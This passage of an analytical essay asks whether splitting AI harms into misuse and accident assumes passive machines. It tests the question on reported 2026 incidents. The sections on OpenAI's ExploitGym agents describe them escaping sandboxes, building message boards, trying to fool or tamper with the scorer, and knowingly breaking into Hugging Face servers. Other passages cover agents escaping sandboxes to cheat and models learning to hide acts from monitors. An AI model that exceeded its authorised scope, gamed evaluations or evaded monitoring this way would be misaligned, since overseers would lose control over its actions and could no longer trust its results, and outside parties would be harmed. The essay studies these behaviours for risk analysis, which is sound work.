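This view does not require AI to be passive in every respect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In the original essay, they also discuss misalignment separately from accidents and misuse, but they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that a system that took commands too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail earlier tests. On this reasoning, nobody would put a robot in charge of cleaning a hospital if it had covered messes with sheets during a month-long trial in an office.

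They also think safety depends on more than the model. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarise one from 2024 by comparing a model that can't be misused to a computer that can't be used for bad things.

These ideas support a serious objection to giving passivity much weight. Someone can accept that an AI agent pursues an objective, as a navigation program does, and still hold that the danger depends on what people allow it to do. A council can close a street to the navigation program. A company can likewise restrict an agent's permissions, monitor what it does, and give it more important work only after it has done less important work well. If those measures succeed, the agent's objective poses no special problem, and the categories of misuse and accident are sufficient.

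Narayanan and Kapoor have since largely kept to their position, with a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offered a middle ground in September between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They wrote that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company "to find how they were being graded". This describes the hack as a means to an end, so they evidently don't need to deny that agents have objectives.

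The AI Futures Project forecasts much faster and more dangerous progress than *AI as Normal Technology* does. The group's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that control is enough if the system is not also aligned. It also disputes that people can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the earlier tests would reveal. They would probably expose the robot with the sheets, since someone would eventually lift one. An agent that gets round locks to finish its work might do very well, because most tests contain no lock worth getting round and testers like agents that finish. The tests are also checks like those in the calculation above, so a company that relies on both early tests and later monitoring can multiply their miss rates only if the agent's behaviour isn't adapted to get past both.

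A different objection concerns blame. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" or "autonomous" is wrong and hampers investigations by hiding how such systems work. It warns that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on the design environment and management's decisions, may end up building the company's defence for it.

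That is a good reason to be careful with the word "rogue", but it doesn't require anyone to treat the agent as passive. If a guard dog bites the postman, its owner can't excuse himself by saying that the dog wanted to. He should have shut the gate because he knew what the dog was like. Similarly, the case against a developer who left an agent connected to other people's servers is stronger if there is evidence that the agent would try to get around restrictions and that the developer knew this.

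## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as test cases

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time and had told them to hack something, but not Hugging Face. They apparently went there because something stored at Hugging Face might help them pass the test. This is the fourth case from the beginning on a far larger scale, complicated by OpenAI's instruction to hack a different target.

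Most of the evidence about the agents' aims comes from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

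### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to get a hidden string of characters, the flag. The agents were told to use only that weakness and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another.

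Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a note in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach, asking for ideas. Others found it and replied. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board by 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way.

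They were wrong, because OpenAI ran no such check. The agents could have handed in their calculated flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it.

METR traces the attack on Hugging Face to this work. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Roughly 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

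Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

### What the developer, the user and the agents were after

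OpenAI was both developer and user, and it wanted a measurement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The intrusion was therefore not misuse under either definition given earlier, even though OpenAI had deliberately set its agents to hacking. It was an accident under Amodei and colleagues' shorter definition.

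METR classified the reasons that 100 of the agents gave, during the busiest hour, for joining the attack. Ninety-seven mentioned getting at the scorer or learning about it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. OpenAI instead writes that the agents looked to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference matters little for classifying the incident, because in both accounts the break-in was a means to a passing score.

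These counts are less reliable than they appear. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify them and had no time to check the results in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could cover and could remove confidential material, although METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, it lost nothing important to its conclusions. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

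The agents' actions are better evidence, and some come close to meeting the route-blocking test for an objective. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took over the shared store and used it to swap messages. On 4 July the store collapsed under their traffic. OpenAI then blocked the weaknesses it had found, replaced the store with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages, and restarted the test on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and a new way to reach the internet.

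Some of this may have been habit, because OpenAI had trained the main model while a message board and unintended internet access were available. But the agent that started the main board in July discovered that it could write to the store and asked for help there only seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible.

The choice of tasks points the same way. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

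(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents seem to have gone looking for other routes mainly when the permitted one led nowhere, much as the model in the maze fetched the key far more often when there was a door to open. This was not a controlled experiment, though. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it allowed them to work, and an impossible task gives an agent no reason to finish early.

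Some evidence also suggests that the break-in was only a means to passing the test. An agent that had organised much of the cheating assigned others to check whether Hugging Face's computers had any connection to the test. They found none, and the first agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. A cleaner check would be to run the agents again after telling them that nobody will look at how they got the flag. If they then submitted their calculated flags and left Hugging Face alone, that would show the attack was a means to passing. METR could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it.

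So the agents were probably not passive with respect to the break-in. The collapse of the store on 4 July was different, because the agents gained nothing from it and lost a tool they depended on. It resembles the overload that the Morris worm caused. Both the break-in and the collapse count as accidents under the two-way division, although the break-in was an accident relative to OpenAI alone and the collapse was one relative to everyone, including the agents.

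It is harder to say whose objective the attack served. Each agent had its own task, yet some ran experiments for the group even though this would almost certainly make them fail that task. One of these agents thought it had almost no chance of succeeding anyway and reasoned, "Sacrifice rational". OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when it gave them a tool for doing so, and they may have generalized this behavior to a setting where nobody wanted it. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, and 44 of the 100 in METR's sample were partly just exploring. As in the maze experiments, the agents seem to have mixed purposeful search with habit.

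The agents do not seem to have mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR checked for this in a smaller sample of transcripts and found no agent that concluded the hacking was an intended part of the task. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. Such objections rarely stopped the agents, however. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

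Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, this knowledge makes the intrusion misalignment rather than a mistake. The earlier example of an agent breaking into a server did not specify whether the agent understood that the server was off limits. Many of OpenAI's agents did understand, at least in the sense that they wrote it down and then acted against it.

### What people called it

Hugging Face had to describe the event before anyone knew where it had come from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the event an "intrusion" that was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a "cyberattack". These descriptions could apply to an agent acting alone, but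 a report to law enforcement suggests a human culprit, and most readers probably assumed that somebody had sent the agent.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event a "security incident during model evaluation" in the title of its first statement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) used "caused", a word that applies equally well to a storm or a faulty cable. The presumed misuse was now being treated as an accident, although people had learned only that no human wanted it, and nothing new about what the agents did inside Hugging Face.

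This partly supports Ngo's point that a breached company may see the same log entries whoever sent the agent. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. But the source mattered afterwards. The Record raised the question of whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had carried out most of the intrusion, whereas Anthropic had responded to the GTG-1002 campaign by banning the attackers' accounts.

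Later descriptions varied more. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis. The programmer Willison (2026) collected material about the case on his blog, including a statement from Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal. Agents had taken over a Modal customer's computing environment and used it as a base. The trade press covered METR's findings in articles such as SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

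| Who | Words | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, introducing its technical report | "unintended", "a byproduct" | Accident |
| OpenAI, on lessons for security | "acting offensively without authorization" | An attacker, though not a human one |
| OpenAI, on lessons for training | "misaligned behavior", "reward hacking" | Misalignment |
| METR | "attack", "misalignment incidents" | Misalignment |
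| Carreira, in Fortune | "wasn't trying to break things" | Accident |
| Bubna, quoted by Willison | "rogue agent" | Misalignment |
| SC Media UK | "colluded to cheat" | Misalignment, with intent on the agents' side |
| Willison's tag for the topic | "accidental cyberattacks" | An accident for people, an attack by agents |

"Byproduct" is the least accurate of these. Sawdust is a byproduct of making a table because it does not help to make the table, but the agents entered Hugging Face hoping this would help them pass the evaluation. OpenAI is more accurate a few lines later, when it writes that the agents acted "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks".

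Carreira's remark is closer to the truth than it may sound. Like a burglar who wants only the silver, the agents sought access, and nothing suggests that they wanted Hugging Face to suffer.

The phrase "accidental cyberattack", which also appears in the subtitle of *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, makes sense despite its apparent contradiction if "accidental" describes OpenAI's part and "attack" describes what the agents did. Someone who could classify the event only as misuse or as an accident would have to drop one of the two words.

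These labels count somewhat against the misdescription claim, which holds that filing such a case under "accident" leads people to picture a passive machine. None of the descriptions in the table suggests a machine that broke down, and even the people who called the event accidental or unintended explained what the agents were trying to do. However, this was a spectacular case with a published record of the agents' reasoning, and most of the people describing it worked in computing. People who read only a brief entry in a government's list of AI accidents might still picture a passive machine.

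### Anthropic's models and other agents under test

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. As in the OpenAI case, the purpose was to test the models and no human wanted outsiders hacked, so this too was an accident in the technical sense.

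The usual explanation for these breaches is that the tests were misconfigured, which directs attention to whoever set up the test and suggests an ordinary accident. But a model in a misconfigured test might break into a real company's server because it mistakes the server for its practice target, like Austin's man who shoots his neighbour's donkey believing it to be his own. Or it might recognise that the server belongs to an outsider and break in because that helps with the task. One could distinguish these cases by telling the model whose server it is and checking whether it stops. Many of OpenAI's agents already had that information about Hugging Face and still broke in.

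Behaviour of the second kind extends beyond OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, METR said that Anthropic had described agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask what "motives" lay behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives, which would be a strange thing to ask about the failure of a passive artifact such as a boiler.

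METR also notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said the incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI models, were separate from the one at Hugging Face. "Unsanctioned" is a more careful word than "rogue" or "accidental" because it means only that nobody gave permission. Investigators still have to find out whether the agent was confused, following a habit or pursuing something.

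### The case for human error

Some people think the agents' aims are a distraction, and that the Hugging Face intrusion was a series of ordinary human mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are "older than the headline" and consist of isolating whatever runs code and watching the credentials that turn a foothold into a breach. It describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but its moves as familiar.

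Plenty of evidence supports this reading. OpenAI built its sandboxes around a store that all the agents shared, and the test contained impossible tasks. Hugging Face users had left credentials where anyone could find them, and Modal's customer had left its environment open to anyone on the internet. Bubna mentions the open environment in the same statement as the "rogue agent", so he gives both readings.

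OpenAI also had warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. After the store collapsed in July, the people leading the incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered, and testing resumed two days after OpenAI took the store offline. Stopping the test at any of these points would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

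These warnings also make it doubtful that the intrusion fits Amodei and colleagues' longer definition of an accident, which requires the harm to be unexpected. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on another company, but it had seen agents leave their sandboxes.

The strongest evidence on this side comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards, which measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The result is preliminary, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, the result suggests that how people set up an agent strongly affects whether it attacks anyone.

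It doesn't follow that the agent was passive, though. OpenAI's remedy included text encouraging the model to stay within bounds, which can work only on a system that takes account of what people tell it when it chooses what to do. Even then it may not be reliable, since the original instructions already ruled out every method but one, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that rule.

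The mistakes explain how the agents could leave the sandbox, but not why they did. A program that fed random inputs to its target could have run there for a month without contacting Hugging Face. OpenAI's account of the training partly explains why the agents left. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library it could not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing both became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. A message board emerged in training too, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the environments.

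Someone who favours human error as the explanation can rightly reply that rewarding a cheat is also a human error, and Amodei and colleagues would describe it that way. But this error gives a system the wrong aims, and closing a hole in the sandbox does not correct them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the shared store. Leaving the keys there was a human mistake, but a second model's use of them suggests that the problem was not confined to the first.

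How much a human mistake matters also depends on what is inside the sandbox. Suppose a sandbox has 50 places where someone could leave a gap, and that each has a 1% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A passive program that happens to touch only one of those places has a 1% chance of getting out, while a thousand agents that try them all and share what they find have about a 39% chance. OpenAI similarly warns that a group of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. The staff who set up the sandbox may have been no more careless than staff at ordinary companies, which seldom run software that looks for their mistakes.

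## The argument that the taxonomy presupposes passive artifacts

The best argument that the division between misuse and accident presupposes passive artifacts concerns what to do about a harm after someone has classed it as one or the other. The argument has five premises.

1. People apply the two-way division by asking whether a person intended the harm.
2. They expect it to cover every harm and to help them choose a remedy.
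3. If a passive artifact causes a harm that no person intended, nothing was working to bring the harm about.
4. If a system with objectives causes a harm that no person intended, the system itself may have been working to bring it about.
5. Harm that something is working to bring about needs different remedies from harm that nothing is working to bring about.

The conclusion is that people who choose remedies by this division take it for granted that AI systems are passive.

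A safety officer at the firm whose agent broke into another company's server might establish that no person wanted the break-in, then turn to the usual remedies for accidents. According to the fifth premise, those remedies are right only if nothing was working towards the break-in. She can infer that from the absence of a human culprit only if the agent is passive, because an agent with objectives could have been working towards the break-in itself. So she has assumed that the agent is passive, perhaps without noticing.

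Strictly, she only has to assume that this harm served none of the agent's objectives, since an artifact can be passive with respect to one harm and not another. The conclusion also doesn't apply to people who say "accident" but choose their remedies some other way. The conclusion is a form of the remedy claim, so it could be right even if the division has no gap and the word "accident" doesn't mislead anyone.

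### Negligence and known side effects

Intention comes in degrees, and many harms fall between misuse and a blameless accident. As Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), an article on AI and legal responsibility, the American Model Penal Code ranks culpable mental states as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Only purpose is clearly misuse. A firm that ignored a known, serious risk that its agent would break into a server was reckless, but the misuse versus accident taxonomy has no obvious class for recklessness.

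Lawyers also define intention more broadly than most people do. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a rule of American tort law that treats people who act knowing that a result is substantially certain as if they had desired it. By that rule, a factory owner who knows that his smoke will drift over the town intends it to, although he does not misuse anything under Anderljung and Hazell's definition.

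Negligence is harder to judge with AI agents because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will claim a harm was unforeseeable because the particular path to it was new or obscure, and argues that this reasoning misplaces responsibility. OpenAI, for example, could call the leaked Hugging Face credentials an obscure path, but the warnings it had received would still count against it.

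Krueger's similar complaint about known side effects is a fair criticism of the two-way division, but it doesn't help anyone resist the conclusion. Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence are all states of the people involved, so a division with a class for each would still leave out what the system was doing. A firm can be just as negligent about a worn brake as about an agent that gets round locks, but replacing the brake fixes the problem, while a new lock won't stop the agent.

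### Gaps and overlaps

The second premise combines two expectations, and many authors disclaim the first. Shah and colleagues state that their areas of risk are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Slattery and colleagues observe that many existing taxonomies put the same risk in several categories to leave nothing out, while others kept their lists short and accepted gaps. They coded the cause of 21% of the risks in their own work as "other", because the source was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

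Overlapping categories need not stop people from setting priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. One risk, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while another, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm that could result from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity, so the experts could rate a risk as among the most severe without settling who or what would intend the harm.

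These authors have given up on tidy categories, but the two-way division still covers every harm. The argument relies mainly on the other expectation, that the classes will guide the choice of remedy. Shah and colleagues share that expectation, and they avoid the argument's conclusion only because they treat harm in which the AI is the adversary as a separate area.

One can also choose a remedy without relying on the category. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, describe how their auditing firm lists the mechanisms that can cause each risk and ties its tests to those mechanisms. A chatbot might leak personal data because someone entered it earlier in the conversation, or because the model memorised it in training. The firm gives the first kind of leak its worst severity rating when it happens in 60% of trials. The threshold for the second is 30%, because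 the user doesn't know the memorised data is there. An auditor who worked this way could call a leak an accident without being misled, because she would look up the mechanism before choosing a test. The conclusion therefore holds only for people who go straight from the category to the remedy.

### What the absence of a culprit shows

The third premise seems to follow from the definition of a passive artifact, but it needs a small correction, because it is true only if no animal or other system with objectives helped cause the harm. Suppose a fox learns to lift the latch on a henhouse. The latch is passive and no person intended the loss of the hens, but the fox was working towards it. If the farmer assumed the latch was faulty and fitted another of the same kind, the fox could open that one too.

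The farmer's mistake is forgetting that something other than a person might want the door open, rather than holding a false belief about latches. Engineers who worked on bridges and reactors could usually forget this without causing harm, which may be why people came to take "nobody intended it" to mean "nothing was trying to do it".

Some authors define accidents more narrowly, which makes the inference safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts accidents with both misuse and misalignment, and describes them as cases where people or AI systems make decisions that lead to harm without realising the consequences. Its comparison is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was lost because of a single missing hyphen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier schemes, including one that puts accidents and malicious use on one pathway to catastrophe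 and AI with misaligned goals on another.

If one first excludes the cases where a system pursued the harm, an accident is a harm that nothing was working towards, and the usual remedies are a reasonable place to start. But misuse and accident then no longer cover every harm. With only two classes, one has to choose between covering every harm and being able to infer from the word "accident" that nothing was pursuing the harm.

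### Whether AI systems really have objectives

The fourth premise would be false if AI systems had no objectives that a harm could serve. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people attribute to them. "Intentionality", in the philosophical sense, means being about something, as a map is about a town. The paper considers an argument, based on Ruth Millikan's theory of language, that a model's words are about things because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. It replies that even if this is right, the theory does not address whether the model does so intentionally, and so cannot justify attributing a mind to it.

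The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks the agent wanted the file as a person would, but the fourth premise requires much less. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, calls agents goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It uses words like "want" in a "purely behaviorist sense", without claiming that the agent feels anything. That is close to the sense of "objective" used here, and it is enough for the argument. Someone securing a system against an agent has to know whether it will try another route when one is blocked, but doesn't have to know whether it has beliefs.

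Inconsistency is a more serious difficulty. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes the objection that a language model's answers are a poor guide to any stable internal states, since it may answer different users or prompts inconsistently. The paper suggests that whether AI systems have such states is largely an empirical matter. Whether an agent behaves consistently could also be called an empirical matter. If an agent tries the window on Monday but gives up at the bolted door on Tuesday, the watchman's bolt has stopped it on only one of the two days, and he may reasonably wonder whether Monday's attempt was a fluke.

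Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a version of this objection for AGI. Such a system might act on many competing rules of thumb, triggered by different situations, rather than consistently pursue one goal. They reply that it could still respond to what is useful. Training keeps the rules of thumb that help with the task, and some of those may be harmful shortcuts. On this account, an agent with no overall plan might get around locks because doing so had often helped it, and it might still be able to get around the next one.

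The evidence from existing systems is uneven. In February 2026 Arghal and colleagues judged the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI to be limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. The later Hugging Face intrusion left far better records, though its agents also seem to have mixed search with habit. But the fourth premise says only that a system *may* have been working towards the harm. It holds as long as the officer cannot rule this out just by finding that no person is to blame, even if most AI systems do not behave this way and none does so all the time.

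### Judging AI without asking what it intended

Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, would let the law avoid the question. Many legal rules depend on the intentions of the person who caused the harm, and AI agents, "at least the ones we currently have", do not have intentions as humans do. If nothing replaced those rules, a company could escape liability by using a program instead of an employee.

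Ayres and Balkin recommend two strategies that courts already use for corporations and for people whose thoughts are hard to discover. A court can ascribe intention to an AI program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can apply an objective standard, asking whether the people who designed, ran or maintained the program took reasonable care, regardless of what anyone was thinking. In both cases the liability falls on people and companies, whom Ayres and Balkin consider the real parties in interest.

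Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of an actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that he understood he was putting people in fear. Otherwise, people might censor themselves for fear of being prosecuted by mistake. A program has no such fear and no political liberty, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

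Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a public figure's crimes and it invents several. A public figure who sues for defamation must normally prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its falsity. It makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot knew or disregarded this, so Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps, such as filtering its output.

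This works well for deciding who should pay. The company that owns the server could recover its losses from the firm that ran the agent without proving anything about the agent's objectives. If courts don't need to consider those objectives, perhaps people who classify risks don't either.

But reasonable care depends on what one is looking after. The keepers of a tortoise and a chimpanzee both owe the public reasonable care, but the chimpanzee's keeper needs a better lock because the chimpanzee will study it. To decide whether a firm was careful enough with an agent, a court would need evidence on whether agents of that kind look for ways around restrictions. The agent's objectives would therefore be relevant evidence even though they are not part of the legal test.

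Ayres and Balkin's two examples, false accusations of crime and copied passages of copyrighted text, are easy cases for their view because neither harm helps the chatbot achieve anything. If a filter blocks a false accusation, the chatbot doesn't look for another way to defame the same person. The break-ins of 2026 would test their view, but the essay dates from November 2024 and could not have discussed them.

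Gervais and Nay, replying to Ayres and Balkin, argue that legal doctrines about intention developed on the assumption that only humans can act intentionally, and that AI agents strain this assumption. Their argument closely resembles the charge against the misuse versus accident taxonomy. They call Ayres and Balkin's position "metaphysical denial", which seems a little harsh, since Ayres and Balkin are willing to have courts ascribe intentions to programs.

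According to Gervais and Nay, intention in law has always depended on more than a person's inner mental state. They cite a 1954 Virginia case in which a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court decided the case by what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. So a court could treat an AI agent's act as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people behind the agent, without making the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay tested whether agents keep pursuing an objective through repeated failures, and they think such persistence is relevant to the court's decision.

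If courts followed this advice, they could find that the break-in was an intentional act, that the firm is liable for it, and that no person intended it. That verdict would be workable, but it would be odd to call it a finding of misuse or of accident.

### How far the remedies overlap

Ngo's observation that measures against misuse and misalignment largely coincide is consistent with the fifth premise, although it looks like an objection. The premise contrasts harms that a person or an AI system is working towards with harms like the car crash, and misuse and misalignment both belong to the first group. If a defence built to stop a person pursuing a harm also stops an AI system pursuing one, that is some evidence that the pursuit matters more than whether a person or an AI system is behind it.

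The premise would be damaged if remedies for ordinary mistakes also worked against purposeful harm, and some do. Shah and colleagues suggest guarding against AI mistakes by avoiding uses where the stakes are extreme, checking the safety of a system's actions, and deploying it in stages. All of these would also help with the break-in, as would cutting the agent's connection to the internet, whatever the agent was after. Someone who relied on measures like these, as Narayanan and Kapoor broadly recommend, would not have to assume that AI is passive.

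Their fourth suggestion for preventing mistakes is to make the system more capable. This could backfire with an agent that gets around locks, as it could with a robot that hacks its reward.

A developer's response to bad behaviour during training can also go wrong. Shah and colleagues want developers to monitor systems in training, but they warn against using the monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the system might learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. For example, if a monitor flags 80 of a model's 100 bad acts a month and the developer trains the model until only 8 are flagged, the model may still be committing all 100.

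| | Flagged before | Missed before | Flagged after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acts come from a simple bug | 80 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| The acts serve an objective, and the model learns to avoid flags | 80 | 20 | 8 | 92 |

If the acts come from a bug, such as a confusion about date formats, training that removes the cause will reduce the missed acts in the same proportion as the flagged ones, leaving ten acts a month. If the acts serve an objective, the training may only move them to places the monitor doesn't cover, leaving all 100. The second row is the worst case, but the developer sees eight flags either way. If she believes the behaviour was an ordinary accident, she has no reason to look further.

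Test results also depend on whether a person or an AI is trying to cause the failure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published figures on how often an early version of GPT-4 revealed an email address from earlier in the conversation. The model never revealed the address when simply asked. After the testers showed it one example of a model disclosing such data, the rate was 51%, and after three examples, 84%. An engineer who thought of leaks only as things that happen by themselves might have run only the first test and reported a rate of zero. People supplied the examples in this case, but a test that leaves out the adversary would be just as uninformative if the adversary were another AI agent.

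### Accident as whatever people did not intend

Many researchers would answer the whole argument by saying that they have only ever used "accident" to mean that no person intended the harm. This reply has good support. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns of "loss-of-control accidents" when discussing AI agents that acquire dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation, and it clearly does not treat those agents as passive. The 2016 definitions also refer only to human intentions.

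This reply preserves much of the taxonomy. The two classes cover every harm, the break-in clearly belongs to one of them, and using the word doesn't presuppose any theory of what AI is like. Byrnes can also still use it to remind newcomers that a disaster can happen without a villain.

The drawback is that "accident" becomes a class defined by what its members lack, like "invertebrate". Vertebrates and invertebrates together cover the whole animal kingdom, but someone who knows only that an animal is an invertebrate doesn't know whether to keep it in water or on land. Likewise, someone who learns that a harm was an accident in this sense knows that punishing a culprit won't prevent the next one, but still knows little about what would prevent it.

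She can find out by asking a second question, whether the harm served an objective of the system. Some definitions of misalignment already include this condition. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. His definition covers the break-in but not the car crash, although both are accidents in the wide sense. A researcher who uses "accident" widely and always asks the second question does not presuppose that AI is passive. But her choice of remedy then depends on the second question rather than on the two-way division.

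### Bob and his business strategist

Grace's story of Bob tests several of the premises at once. She defines misuse, misalignment and accident by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it, but an error caused it. Bob buys an AI business strategist despite his suspicions about where such purchases lead, and his case comes close to fitting all three definitions.

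Bob would rather have a good business in the meantime and a worthless future than a struggling business and a long and glorious human future. He doesn't want the worthless future for its own sake, but Grace thinks his preference sounds like misuse. The tort rule about substantial certainty probably wouldn't apply to him, because he only suspects what will happen and his purchase, one of very many, hardly changes the odds. If a court could treat all the buyers as a single person who knew where the purchases were leading, it might well decide that this person intended the result.

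The outcome also fits her other two definitions. The systems wanted it, at least in the behaviourist sense, and letting Bob decide may have been an error by others. Grace says of Bob and the AI that "they chose it together", and denies that one can always trace an outcome to one party's values. She regards what happens in the story as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a strange exception.

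She compares Bob to businesses that use petrol vehicles even though their leaders believe that climate change will be a catastrophe in hundreds of years. If Bob had bought a delivery van instead, he would still be knowingly trading distant people's welfare for his own, along with millions of other buyers, and it would be just as hard to say whether he intended the damage. A van is a passive artifact, so much of what makes Bob's story hard to classify has nothing to do with passivity.

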